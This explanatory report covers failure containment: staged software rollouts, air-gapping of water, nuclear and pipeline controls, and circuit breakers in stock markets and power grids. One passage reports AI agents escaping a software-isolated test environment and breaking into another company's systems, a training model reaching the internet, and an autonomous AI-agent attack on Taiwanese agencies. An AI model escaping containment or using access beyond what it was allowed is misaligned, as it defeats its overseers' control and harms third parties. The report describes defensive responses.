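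Releasing the policy data in stages would have helped. In a text that the software company Ventrata reproduces on its status page, Google identifies a feature flag as another missing gap. This switch keeps new code inactive until engineers turn it on, one region at a time, beginning with internal projects. Google thought that a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. GitLab, which relied on Google's cloud, recorded the damage in its *Incident Review*. Its alarms went off at 18:06 UTC, about 20 minutes after the policy change, and its services had fully recovered by 20:46.

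### Faults that pass every stage

By October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door was releasing customers' settings in stages, with a health check at each, but it still failed twice that month (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). On 9 October the checks had blocked a faulty item, but staff clearing it up by hand bypassed the protection and let it through. Availability dropped by about 6 percent in Europe and 16 percent in Africa.

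On 29 October the faulty settings passed every stage without anyone bypassing the safeguards, because they caused a crash only during a clean-up step that ran after the health checks. The system then saved them as its "last known good" copy, the one it would have used to recover. Servers had to rebuild their settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft has since moved the clean-up step ahead of the health check, lengthened the waits, and added a separate process on each server, called Food Taster, that loads new settings before the live system does.

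Longer waits would not have prevented the outage that hit Microsoft 365, an email and office service, on 12 November 2026. A Microsoft executive said the faulty update had gone through weeks of staged release and then run for three months without trouble (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect that appeared only under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the email servers, and North America was at its daily peak.

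During Microsoft's Outlook outage, the system moved traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones and overloaded those too. Rerouting spread this overload cascade, although it had kept Cloudflare's Dallas fault local five months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism meant to contain the failure did not work. Microsoft now plans to divide its capacity into smaller zones so that an overload in one cannot draw on all the others.

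### What waiting costs

Cloudflare made both of its failed changes as part of its efforts to keep ahead of attackers, and urgent security fixes have to wait as long as other changes. On Azure Front Door, a customer's change reached the whole network in 5 to 10 minutes before October 2025. Afterwards it took about 45 minutes, and by March 2026 about 20. A customer who wants to block an attack or undo a mistake waits just as long. For a week after the second outage, Microsoft blocked customers' changes altogether.

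How much of this delay is necessary depends on how quickly faults appear. On 5 December, Cloudflare's alarms went off three minutes after the change, and on 18 November an automatic test detected a problem three minutes after the first customer errors. A first stage of five or ten minutes would probably have caught both faults, with little delay even in an emergency. The December change that broke the network turned off an internal testing tool and, unlike the urgent change, could have waited. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes to the whole network are "rarely necessary".

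Catching faults that appear more slowly requires a much longer wait. Microsoft holds its daily updates of attack signatures for more than 12 hours, so an attacker with a new method may have that long before the filter recognises it. Neither Microsoft nor Cloudflare estimates how many attacks succeed during such waits, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft waits too long or Cloudflare did not wait long enough.

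Building the stages is also expensive, and Gergely notes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that nobody sees the benefit when they work. He thinks smaller companies, which gain more from changing their products quickly, should often release settings changes without stages.

### One supplier or several

Dan Geer, who had proposed manual fallbacks in 2018, drew a different lesson from the CrowdStrike outage. A week after it, he argued in *It Is Time to Act* (Geer, 2024) that cascades are unavoidable if any technology becomes universal, however carefully its maker releases updates. He wrote that markets tend to settle on about three suppliers, and do so faster without regulation. He concluded that security policy and competition policy can no longer be separate. On this view, the most important gap is between suppliers, because a fault at one company affects only its own customers.

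Cloudflare's outages offer some accidental support. The company was running two versions of its core software while it moved customers from the old one to the new one. In November the new version returned errors, while customers on the old one who did not use bot scores noticed nothing. In December only the old version failed. Neither version was safer overall, but each outage spared some customers who would have been affected if everyone had been on the version that failed.

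The React emergency is evidence for both sides. React was close to the universal technology that Geer warned about, so one flaw threatened sites everywhere. But because so many of those sites used Cloudflare, a single company could begin to shield them all at once, whereas many small suppliers would each have had to build a filter. Customers can create a gap themselves by paying for a second supplier as a backup, as Gergely advises, although part of Cloudflare's appeal had been that they did not need one. The two suppliers may still depend on the same specialist firm further down the supply chain, and Geer warned that large suppliers cannot see the shared risks such firms create.

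## Does disconnecting critical equipment from networks protect it?

Staged rollouts guard against a supplier's mistakes, but water plants, power stations and pipelines also have to guard against outsiders who want to operate their machinery. The simplest defence is to keep that machinery off the network. Disconnection stops attackers who can get in only through the network. It works less well against malicious software that somebody carries in, and it does nothing about faults already in the system. The machinery also tends to be less fully disconnected than the people in charge believe.

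Programmable logic controllers run much of this machinery. They are small computers that read a sensor, such as one measuring the water level in a tank, and respond by opening a valve or starting a pump. Engineers call the controllers and the networks around them operational technology, to distinguish them from office computers. Attackers can steal or destroy files on an office computer, but by taking over a controller they can flood a street or empty a water tower.

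### How industrial sites separate their networks

The usual design divides a site into zones. The main US reference, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), recommends an office zone, a control zone, and a buffer zone of shared servers between them, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026).

Suppose a manager at a water company wants to see the tank levels. The control room's server copies the readings to a machine in the buffer zone, where the manager reads them. One firewall lets the readings out of the control zone, another lets the manager into the buffer zone, and neither lets anything else through. An intruder who steals the manager's password can see the readings, but to reach the pumps must break into the buffer machine and then get past the control zone's firewall.

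Firewalls need constant upkeep, and their rules are easy to get wrong. That is one reason private companies have begun to buy one-way links, which defence and intelligence agencies have used for decades, according to Security Magazine. The water company could replace its inner firewall with one, and the manager would still get the readings.

Control systems often depend on the office network for easily overlooked services, such as checking passwords, setting clocks and storing backups, and they may stop working without them. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore tells operators to remove these dependencies before disconnecting. It also recommends disconnecting all the vital systems at once as a test, since testing only one may miss its reliance on the others.

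The agency accepts that some operators cannot do this. A company whose pumping stations are spread over a region may have to use a telephone company's lines, and the agency advises such companies to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt all traffic on them. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic or forging commands, but the pumping stations still lose contact if the telephone company has an outage.

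### Davis-Besse and the nuclear rule

In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's firewall would have stopped it, but the worm first infected a contractor's network, which had its own line into the plant's business network behind the firewall. From there it reached the plant's control-side network. The plant had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier. The worm's traffic clogged the network and disabled a display of the reactor's most important safety readings for nearly five hours.

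Nobody was in danger, because the reactor had been shut down for repairs since the previous year and the operators still had older analog instruments, which the worm could not affect because they shared nothing with the system that failed. The gap failed because the people responsible for the firewall had overlooked one path.

In 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that requires plants to protect their safety, security, and emergency preparedness functions from cyberattack, along with any supporting equipment whose loss would harm them. The rule sets out what to protect, although people often describe it as a requirement to isolate reactors. A separate, revised guide, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), describes methods that the commission's staff accept. In the accepted design, the most important systems may send data to less protected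 networks but receive nothing from them. Each plant writes its own security plan, which the commission approves and can enforce.

In practice, critical safety systems at nuclear plants have no direct or indirect link to the internet, because of either an air gap or isolating hardware, according to *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. There is some evidence that this helps. In 2017 hackers got into the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The company reported no effect on operations because the control systems were on a separate network. The hackers may only have been after information, though, so nobody knows whether the separation would have stopped a determined attempt to reach the control systems.

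A nuclear plant is also unusually easy to isolate. It occupies one site, is staffed day and night, and can afford the hardware. Even so, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes existing reactors' security as a checklist that relies heavily on air gaps. It expects future designs to start by identifying the worst consequences, then work out the protection needed against each.

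### Stuxnet, Maersk and Colonial Pipeline

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of malicious software that crossed an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no internet connection, by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Researchers generally think it travelled on USB sticks, possibly carried unknowingly by contractors. Every isolated site occasionally needs to bring in files, and the more network links it cuts, the more it depends on USB sticks and laptops. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the machines isolated sites use to check these sticks for malicious code may not get updates.

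Stuxnet took the resources of a government (most analysts think two, the United States and Israel). An air gap still keeps out the far larger number of attackers who cannot get anything into the facility.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had no such protection when the NotPetya malware struck in June 2017. NotPetya started as a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread through Maersk's worldwide network. The company later had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Its ships could still sail, but staff at many of its port terminals could not tell which container belonged to whom. The recovery reportedly depended on a single server in Ghana. Maersk kept its records of who could log in to what on about 150 servers that constantly copied one another, which protected the records if any one server failed. NotPetya wiped all of them except the one in Ghana,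 which a power cut had knocked offline before the attack.

This is good evidence for keeping an offline copy, though Maersk had one only by luck. It is weaker evidence on whether Maersk should have isolated its terminals, because an isolated terminal without the shipping records would have had the same trouble.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shows the same dependence more clearly. In May 2021 criminals attacked its business network with ransomware, and the company itself shut the pipeline down for five days. Computertrends, a Czech technology magazine, attributes the shutdown to the loss of the billing system, but the company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that it was meant to keep the attack from reaching the pipeline's controls.

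The two explanations call for different remedies. If the company feared that the attack would spread, an air gap it trusted between the two networks would have let the fuel keep flowing. If it could not run the pipeline without knowing whom to bill, even a perfect air gap around the controls would not have helped, and it needed another way to track billing for a week. The company may well have had both reasons.

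### The attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than thirty community water systems in Minnesota. Stengle and Tucker's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Systems Being Investigated* (2026) reports that in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. For a time the city had only the water in its tower, and it asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but its crews ran them by hand.

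The "more than thirty" systems are those where investigators confirmed malicious activity, and many of them may have had no interruption. The damage was worse elsewhere. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states, with lost pressure and flooding among the effects. Lost pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA reported that some utilities had to tell people to boil their water. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

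The attackers used a crude method, finding controllers that anyone on the internet could reach, then changing their network addresses and passwords to lock the operators out. CISA observed attacks on more than 100 exposed water systems that month, most often through a controller attached directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). This was a common-mode failure. The towns shared a weakness, in some cases because the same outside firm had set up their networks, so the attack did not have to spread from one town to the next. Each town needed its own gap between its controllers and the internet, because a gap between the towns would not have helped.

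On 30 July CISA urged operators to take such controllers off the internet as soon as possible, but it still allowed remote access through a gateway or an encrypted connection, rather than directly to the controller. Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities* reports that many of the controllers had no barrier between them and the internet. The attacks are therefore strong evidence for having some barrier, but they are not evidence that an air gap would have worked better than a well-kept firewall and a good password.

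These incidents are also evidence for having fallbacks. Most of the affected utilities kept operating by switching to manual control, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, and the FBI listed the ability to do so among the factors that determined how severe the effects were for each utility.

### A missing cable and a setting that says "no internet"

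A system may be called "offline" because it has no cable, modem or radio that leads outside, or because it sits on equipment that has an outside connection but is set not to use it. The setting is cheaper and easier to change, but a mistake, a software flaw or an intruder can change it too. The Australian Signals Directorate rates separating networks only by settings on shared equipment as "minimally effective" and accepts it only as a stopgap.

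In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment separated from the internet only by software and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then closed many of the routes its models might use to get online, but kept some for measurement, logging and checking logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had AI agents look for weaknesses in the services it had kept, and they found some in almost every one. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models.

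OpenAI now trains those models without live internet access, giving them stored copies of web pages instead. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes network barriers that cut off the whole cluster of computers, in addition to the restrictions on each model, and teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to get out. OpenAI also concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, so it monitors what the models do.

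Training models without live internet access isolates them much more than a setting on one machine does, but it does not physically disconnect the data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in remarks reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) that disconnecting them completely would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten replies telling the company to just unplug the models. He said these people did not realise how many tools training uses, or that thousands of researchers change the test environments. A month later the company had found a way to do without the live internet,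 so the replies were partly right.

### Vaughan's proposal

Erik Vaughan, an entrepreneur who runs his company largely with AI agents, used the July escape to argue for air gaps in a 2026 conference speech. According to Computertrends, he reasoned that making AI models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, whereas limiting what they can reach is an engineering problem that people already know how to solve. He argued that ordinary defences had worked because skilled attackers were scarce and needed weeks to find the one badly configured machine in a network, but that AI removes this scarcity. He pointed to an almost autonomous attack in July by up to eight AI agents on Taiwan's government email, its nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

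Vaughan would take systems off the public internet only if their takeover could endanger lives on a large scale. His list covers power grid control, water and sewage works, national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres, and weapons command.

His first rule is that nothing gets in from outside. The systems would run on their own networks over dedicated lines, with one-way links wherever data has to leave. He dismisses the cost of the lines because power companies own so much unused optical fibre along their routes that they rent it out.

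His second rule forbids AI inside the isolated network, whether as a controller, an operator or an agent that can move a valve. An air gap keeps out AI from outside but not AI that the site's operator installs, and suppliers already sell AI agents for "fully disconnected" sites. A model could still read the data through a one-way link and advise a person, who would then decide.

The Minnesota attacks support Vaughan's first rule only in part. He says himself that the attackers needed no AI, because the controllers had default passwords. His list would have covered those water systems, but so would much cheaper measures. The second rule is less of a burden than it appears. A person who acts on a model's advice loses minutes, and the power grid devices that must act within seconds are simple automatic breakers that need no AI. Vaughan would still have to define AI, because forecasting programs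 that learn from data have long helped to run power grids.

He concedes the example of Stuxnet, saying that isolation cannot stop an intelligence service with an agent inside the plant. But he argues that an attack that a machine might otherwise carry out by accident once again needs a person, a plan and physical presence. That seems right, though the person need not be an agent and may not know that the USB stick they bring in is infected.

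His reading of Colonial Pipeline is less convincing. He concludes that the boundary should go around systems where physical harm is possible, not around every system. But if billing problems stopped the fuel, a boundary around the physical equipment would not have helped. Fuel pipelines are also missing from his list.

Dedicated lines keep outsiders from connecting directly, but they can still carry an attack from a member whose own systems have been breached. Vaughan offers SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment orders, as a working example of private connections. In 2016 thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent false orders over SWIFT and stole $81 million. The network passed the orders on because they came from a genuine member.

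### What disconnection costs

An isolated system gets its security fixes late, because someone has to carry them in. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells security services to operators of such systems, argues in POWER magazine that AI can now find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, so every step of fixing software has to speed up. How strongly this counts against air gaps depends on how often anything hostile reaches the isolated machine.

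In a hypothetical example, a new flaw appears every 90 days. A controller connected to the network gets the fix within nine days, so it is vulnerable at most a tenth of the time. An isolated controller gets fixes only on a quarterly visit, by which time the next flaw has appeared, so it is always vulnerable. The connected controller receives 1,000 hostile contacts a year, while the isolated one is exposed to twelve USB sticks, of which one in a hundred is infected.

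| Controller | Hostile contacts a year | Share of time vulnerable | Contacts that could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected and promptly fixed | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Isolated and fixed quarterly | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Believed isolated, with a forgotten modem | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

The isolated controller does about 800 times better than the connected one, even though it gets fixes late. The controller with a forgotten modem does ten times worse than the connected one, because it also gets fixes late but isn't actually isolated.

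Forgotten connections are common. CISA warned even well-run water utilities to look for undocumented modems, fitted by operators, suppliers or installers, that routine scans miss. Vaughan cites a CISA report on election systems in which the "air gap" was often only assumed, and testers took full control of the network within hours or days. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants operators to keep testing whether anything can still get across throughout a period of isolation.

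People usually add such connections to keep remote monitoring, which is a good reason. In a town with six unstaffed wells, towers and pumping stations, three two-hour inspection rounds a day would take most of one person's working day, every day of the year. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes the security company Tenable on small utilities, which typically have tight budgets and nobody whose job is to secure the controls. If ordered to disconnect, some of them would probably install another modem. A one-way link that reports levels and alarms would remove much of the temptation, but somebody would still have to drive out to restart a pump.

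Isolation also does not prevent failures that start inside a plant. None of the four failures at Three Mile Island came over a network. A worn valve, a mistyped setting or a resentful employee is just as dangerous in an isolated plant, and perhaps more so, because outside specialists who might have noticed the problem can no longer see the readings. Neighbouring operators also lose sight of each other's systems. This is dangerous on a power grid, as a German operator learned in 2006 after overlooking its neighbour's limit. A power company's lines can stay connected to its neighbours' after it isolates its computers, so the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to agree with their neighbours in advance on how to work together manually.

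## What have automatic cut-offs in stock markets and power grids shown?

Stock exchanges and power grids cannot be taken off the network as a water plant's controls can, because they exist to connect buyers with sellers and power stations with customers. They rely instead on automatic breakers, which respond to a price, current, voltage or frequency. Breakers have confined some failures to part of a market or grid but have spread others. In January 2016, Chinese regulators suspended a new stock-market breaker after four trading days. How well a breaker works depends largely on where its threshold is set and whether it measures the right thing.

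### What a trading halt does

The Dow fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987, and a year later American exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts. The current rule, described in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), depends on the S&P 500 index, which a computer checks every second. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts can each happen once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The false tweet of 2013 moved the index by less than 1 percent, far too little to trigger a halt.

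According to *Critical Market Crashes*, a trading halt gives brokers time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect margin, the extra money that people who trade with borrowed funds must put up when prices fall. It also gives everyone else time to find out whether the news is true.

Suppose a rumour prompts shareholders to try to sell 50,000 shares of a company within a second, when buy orders near the last price of $100 cover only 10,000. The remaining sellers accept lower and lower offers, and the price reaches $92 before most buyers have read the news. During a halt, the exchange collects orders without carrying them out, then restarts trading with an auction at the single price at which the most shares change hands. If enough buyers still think the shares are worth $97, the auction will settle near $97. If the rumour is true, few buyers come, and the halt only delays the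 fall.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greece, a fund manager's program set out to sell about $4 billion of E-minis, contracts that follow the S&P 500 and trade in Chicago, according to Drum (2010). At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in half a second. The last six points took five milliseconds, according to Donohue (2010). Those final sales came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale pushed the price down towards the level that would trigger the next order.

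The exchange had a breaker for this situation, which stopped trading for five seconds while still accepting new orders. Trading resumed slightly above the low, and the price rose more than 40 points within three minutes. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the pause did not remove the original pressure. It seems to have interrupted the chain of stop orders long enough for buyers to come back.

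Regulators dated the recovery to the same moment. In slides from that month, the SEC (2010), which oversees US stock markets, wrote "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality" (Stop Logic is the breaker's name). This establishes when the recovery began but not that the breaker caused it, and Donohue had a reason to credit the breaker because he ran the company that owns the exchange.

The best evidence that the pause in E-mini trading helped comes from individual shares that were not paused. Some kept falling for minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in several of them, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges, which had no such rule and fewer buyers. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, nearly two minutes after New York had slowed trading in it. The comparison with the E-mini is imperfect,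 because individual shares always have fewer buyers than a contract on the whole index.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. At its lowest point the Dow was down about 9 percent, short of the first threshold of 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at about 2:32.

Exchanges have moved the first threshold back and forth ever since 1988.

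| Rule from | First threshold | Longest first halt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 Dow points, then 12% | 1 hour | Never tripped |
| 1997 | 350 Dow points, about 5.4% when adopted | 30 minutes | Tripped in October 1997, when 350 points was only 4.5% |
| 1998 | 10% of the Dow | 1 hour | Did not trip in May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes | Did not trip in August 2015, tripped four times in March 2020 |

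The 1997 halt was probably a false trip. The threshold was set in points, so as the Dow rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger it. SEC staff found that a fall of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that the market had run out of buyers. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a common view that the closeness of the two thresholds and the prospect of closure may have added to the selling.

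### 1,278 pauses in one day

After May 2010 the exchanges also gave each share its own circuit breaker. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band was 5 percent either way, or 10 percent in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. If the best available price stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped everywhere for at least five minutes.

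The circuit breakers faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Prices had fallen overnight, and many investors rushed to sell when the market opened at 9:30. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the breakers tripped 1,278 times, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

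An exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of its basket of shares, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They cannot do that without knowing what the basket is worth, and almost half of the shares in the funds had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of the exchange's own safeguards. The late openings don't explain everything, though. A large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung violently, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

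The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covered three funds that hold the same S&P 500 shares. It tracked the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which widens when a market works badly. In the two funds where trading never paused, the gap was about six times its usual size. In the third, trading paused twice, and between the pauses the gap reached more than 250 times its usual size. Of the 462 funds in the analysis, 90 paused, one of them 11 times. Pausing a fund while nearly identical funds keep trading may drive buyers away, but trouble in a fund also causes pauses, and the comparison doesn't show which came first.

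Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker relied on an index that understated the fall. The largest S&P 500 fund was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, but the official index was down only 5.2 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the findings of SEC staff, attributes the gap to the index's use of Friday's closing price for every share that its main exchange had not yet opened. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40. An accurate index would have tripped the breaker and stopped trading through the recovery, which would have protected the people who sold at the bottom but inconvenienced everyone else.

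Regulators then changed two details. If a share has no trade in its opening auction, the band now starts from the previous day's closing price, which the SEC thought might prevent unnecessary pauses. Under the order in the Federal Register (2017), other exchanges must also wait for the main exchange to resume trading after a pause. Previously, they could resume ten minutes after the pause began, even if the main exchange had not.

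### March 2020

The market-wide breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. It halted trading at 9:34, 9:35 and 9:30 a.m. on the first three days and at 12:56 p.m. on the last. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had traded.

The equipment stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, and all S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of each halt's end. But the Chicago exchange had to stop its index contracts by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

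The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without harm, citing smaller second-to-second price swings after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade group, also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, according to DerivSource. Both groups represent exchanges that run the breakers, so their before-and-after comparison deserves scrutiny. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and SEC staff had found that the first 15 minutes are ordinarily the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have swung less by 9:50 with or without a halt. The midday halt of 18 March is a cleaner test. After it, the index's loss for the day grew from 7 percent to 9.8 percent, then narrowed to 5.2 percent by the close.

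Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that he saw no obvious signs of a market breaking down as the index neared the threshold. He thought investors were repricing shares because they had learned something terrible about the economy.

### The magnet effect

A breaker can also cause the fall it is supposed to stop. If traders expect a halt, those who need to sell will hurry to do so first, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

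The usual example is the circuit breaker that took effect in China in January 2016, after share prices fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7 percent. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. and 7 percent at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it hit 5 percent at 9:42 a.m. and 7 percent at 9:58, so the market traded for only about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the breaker from Friday.

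Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* reports that the regulators' spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. The rule gave traders a reason to sell quickly, because once the first halt ended, a further fall of 2 percent would stop them from selling until the next day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains how this could happen even if nobody panics. Its model has two kinds of investor who disagree about a company's prospects. Without a breaker, the price is roughly an average of the two valuations, weighted by each side's wealth. If optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and optimists hold 80 percent of the wealth, the price is about $98. The optimists also borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, which is safe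 only if they can sell quickly when bad news arrives.

Optimists can't sell while the market is closed, and any who are still in debt could lose everything before it reopens. They must therefore pay off their loans before a closure, and the pessimists must be willing to hold some of the shares, which they will do only at $90. The price at closure therefore has to equal the pessimists' valuation, however little money the pessimists have. If the threshold is $90, the market closes when the price would have been about $98 without the breaker.

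Everyone in the model anticipates this, so the optimists start to sell as the price nears the threshold. The price falls and swings more widely, and the market is more likely to reach the threshold than if the threshold did not exist. The effect is stronger when there are few pessimists, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation. If the wealth shares in the example had been reversed, the price would have started near $92.

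The breaker makes an extremely large one-day fall less likely, almost by definition, but it makes medium-sized swings more common. The model also implies that a regulator who relies on price records from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, and so may set it to trip too easily.

The 2017 version of the model assumes a market with no flaws for a halt to correct, so a halt could hardly help. Chen and his co-authors described this as a way to measure the harm halts do. In a later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they concluded that a breaker harms investors who trade mainly to share risk but can help if trading is mainly irrational speculation.

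It is less certain whether the effect exists in real markets. Chen and colleagues examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that trading and price swings increased at an accelerating rate as the index neared a threshold, which is what the model predicts. But prices swing more in any steep fall, so it is hard to separate the threshold's effect from that of the bad news that brought the market near it.

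Jian and colleagues had a better comparison, since China's index also made a large move during a period without the breaker. They found that ordinary price swings did not increase near the threshold. Sudden price jumps became more likely, which did not happen in the period without a breaker. Orders to trade immediately rose before a halt, while the supply of waiting orders did not. This is decent evidence for a magnet effect, though it rests on four trading days in a market that had crashed a few months earlier.

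The MWCB Working Group saw no such effect in the United States. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent, close to the 7 percent threshold, and then turned back up. On the four days when trading was halted, the index fell further after the halt, to lows 8 to 12.2 percent down, but never reached the 13 percent threshold. These observations provide some evidence about the 13 percent threshold but little about the 7 percent one, because on three of the four days the index crossed it so soon after the opening that traders had hardly any time to rush to trade before the halt. Jian and colleagues list earlier studies with findings on both sides, most of them about limits on single shares.

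### How a power grid disconnects itself

A protective relay measures the current and voltage at one end of a power line and opens a switch if it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the wire. Without relays, a single short circuit could melt the line or burn out a transformer that takes many months to replace. The current in a line does not change in anticipation of a relay opening it.

Many relays detect a fault by dividing the voltage by the current, since a short circuit makes the current surge and the voltage sag. The higher the result, the further away the fault is. The relay acts almost at once on a fault on its own line. If the fault seems to lie beyond the end of the line, the relay waits a second or more and acts only if the relay nearer the fault has failed to.

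This backup function is the one that can mistake a heavily loaded line for a faulty one. If normal voltage and current are both set at 100, the ratio of voltage to current is 1, and a relay might trip when it falls below 0.5. A distant short circuit with a voltage of 60 and a current of 300 gives a ratio of 0.2, so the relay correctly trips. But a line carrying twice its normal current at 90 percent of normal voltage gives 0.45, so the relay also trips, even though there is no short circuit.

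Other relays cut off customers. All the large generators on a grid turn in step, producing current at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers take more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays in continental Europe start to cut off blocks of customers at 49 cycles a second, and by 48 they have cut off almost half of all demand. Each relay measures the frequency itself, so the scheme works even if the telephone lines are down.

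Relays can also split a grid into islands by opening the lines between regions that have fallen out of step. These breaks seldom fall where an engineer would have put them.

### Three blackouts

On 14 August 2003, three major power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had allowed to grow too tall. Relays correctly disconnected the lines, but the control room operators did not notice because their alarm software had failed without alerting them. The load moved onto other lines in an overload cascade. At 4:05 p.m., the backup relay on a fourth major line mistook heavy current and low voltage for a distant fault and disconnected the line. Within about eight minutes, relays had opened lines and shut down power stations from Michigan to New York and Ontario, leaving 50 million people without electricity.

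The US-Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth transmission line disconnected would have prevented it. Nobody ordered the cut, and no automatic equipment was set to make it. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. Relays spread the failure by disconnecting lines and power plants, but they also limited it. Most of New England separated from the failing grid and kept its power, and because the relays had disconnected equipment before it could burn, operators could restart most of it within days.

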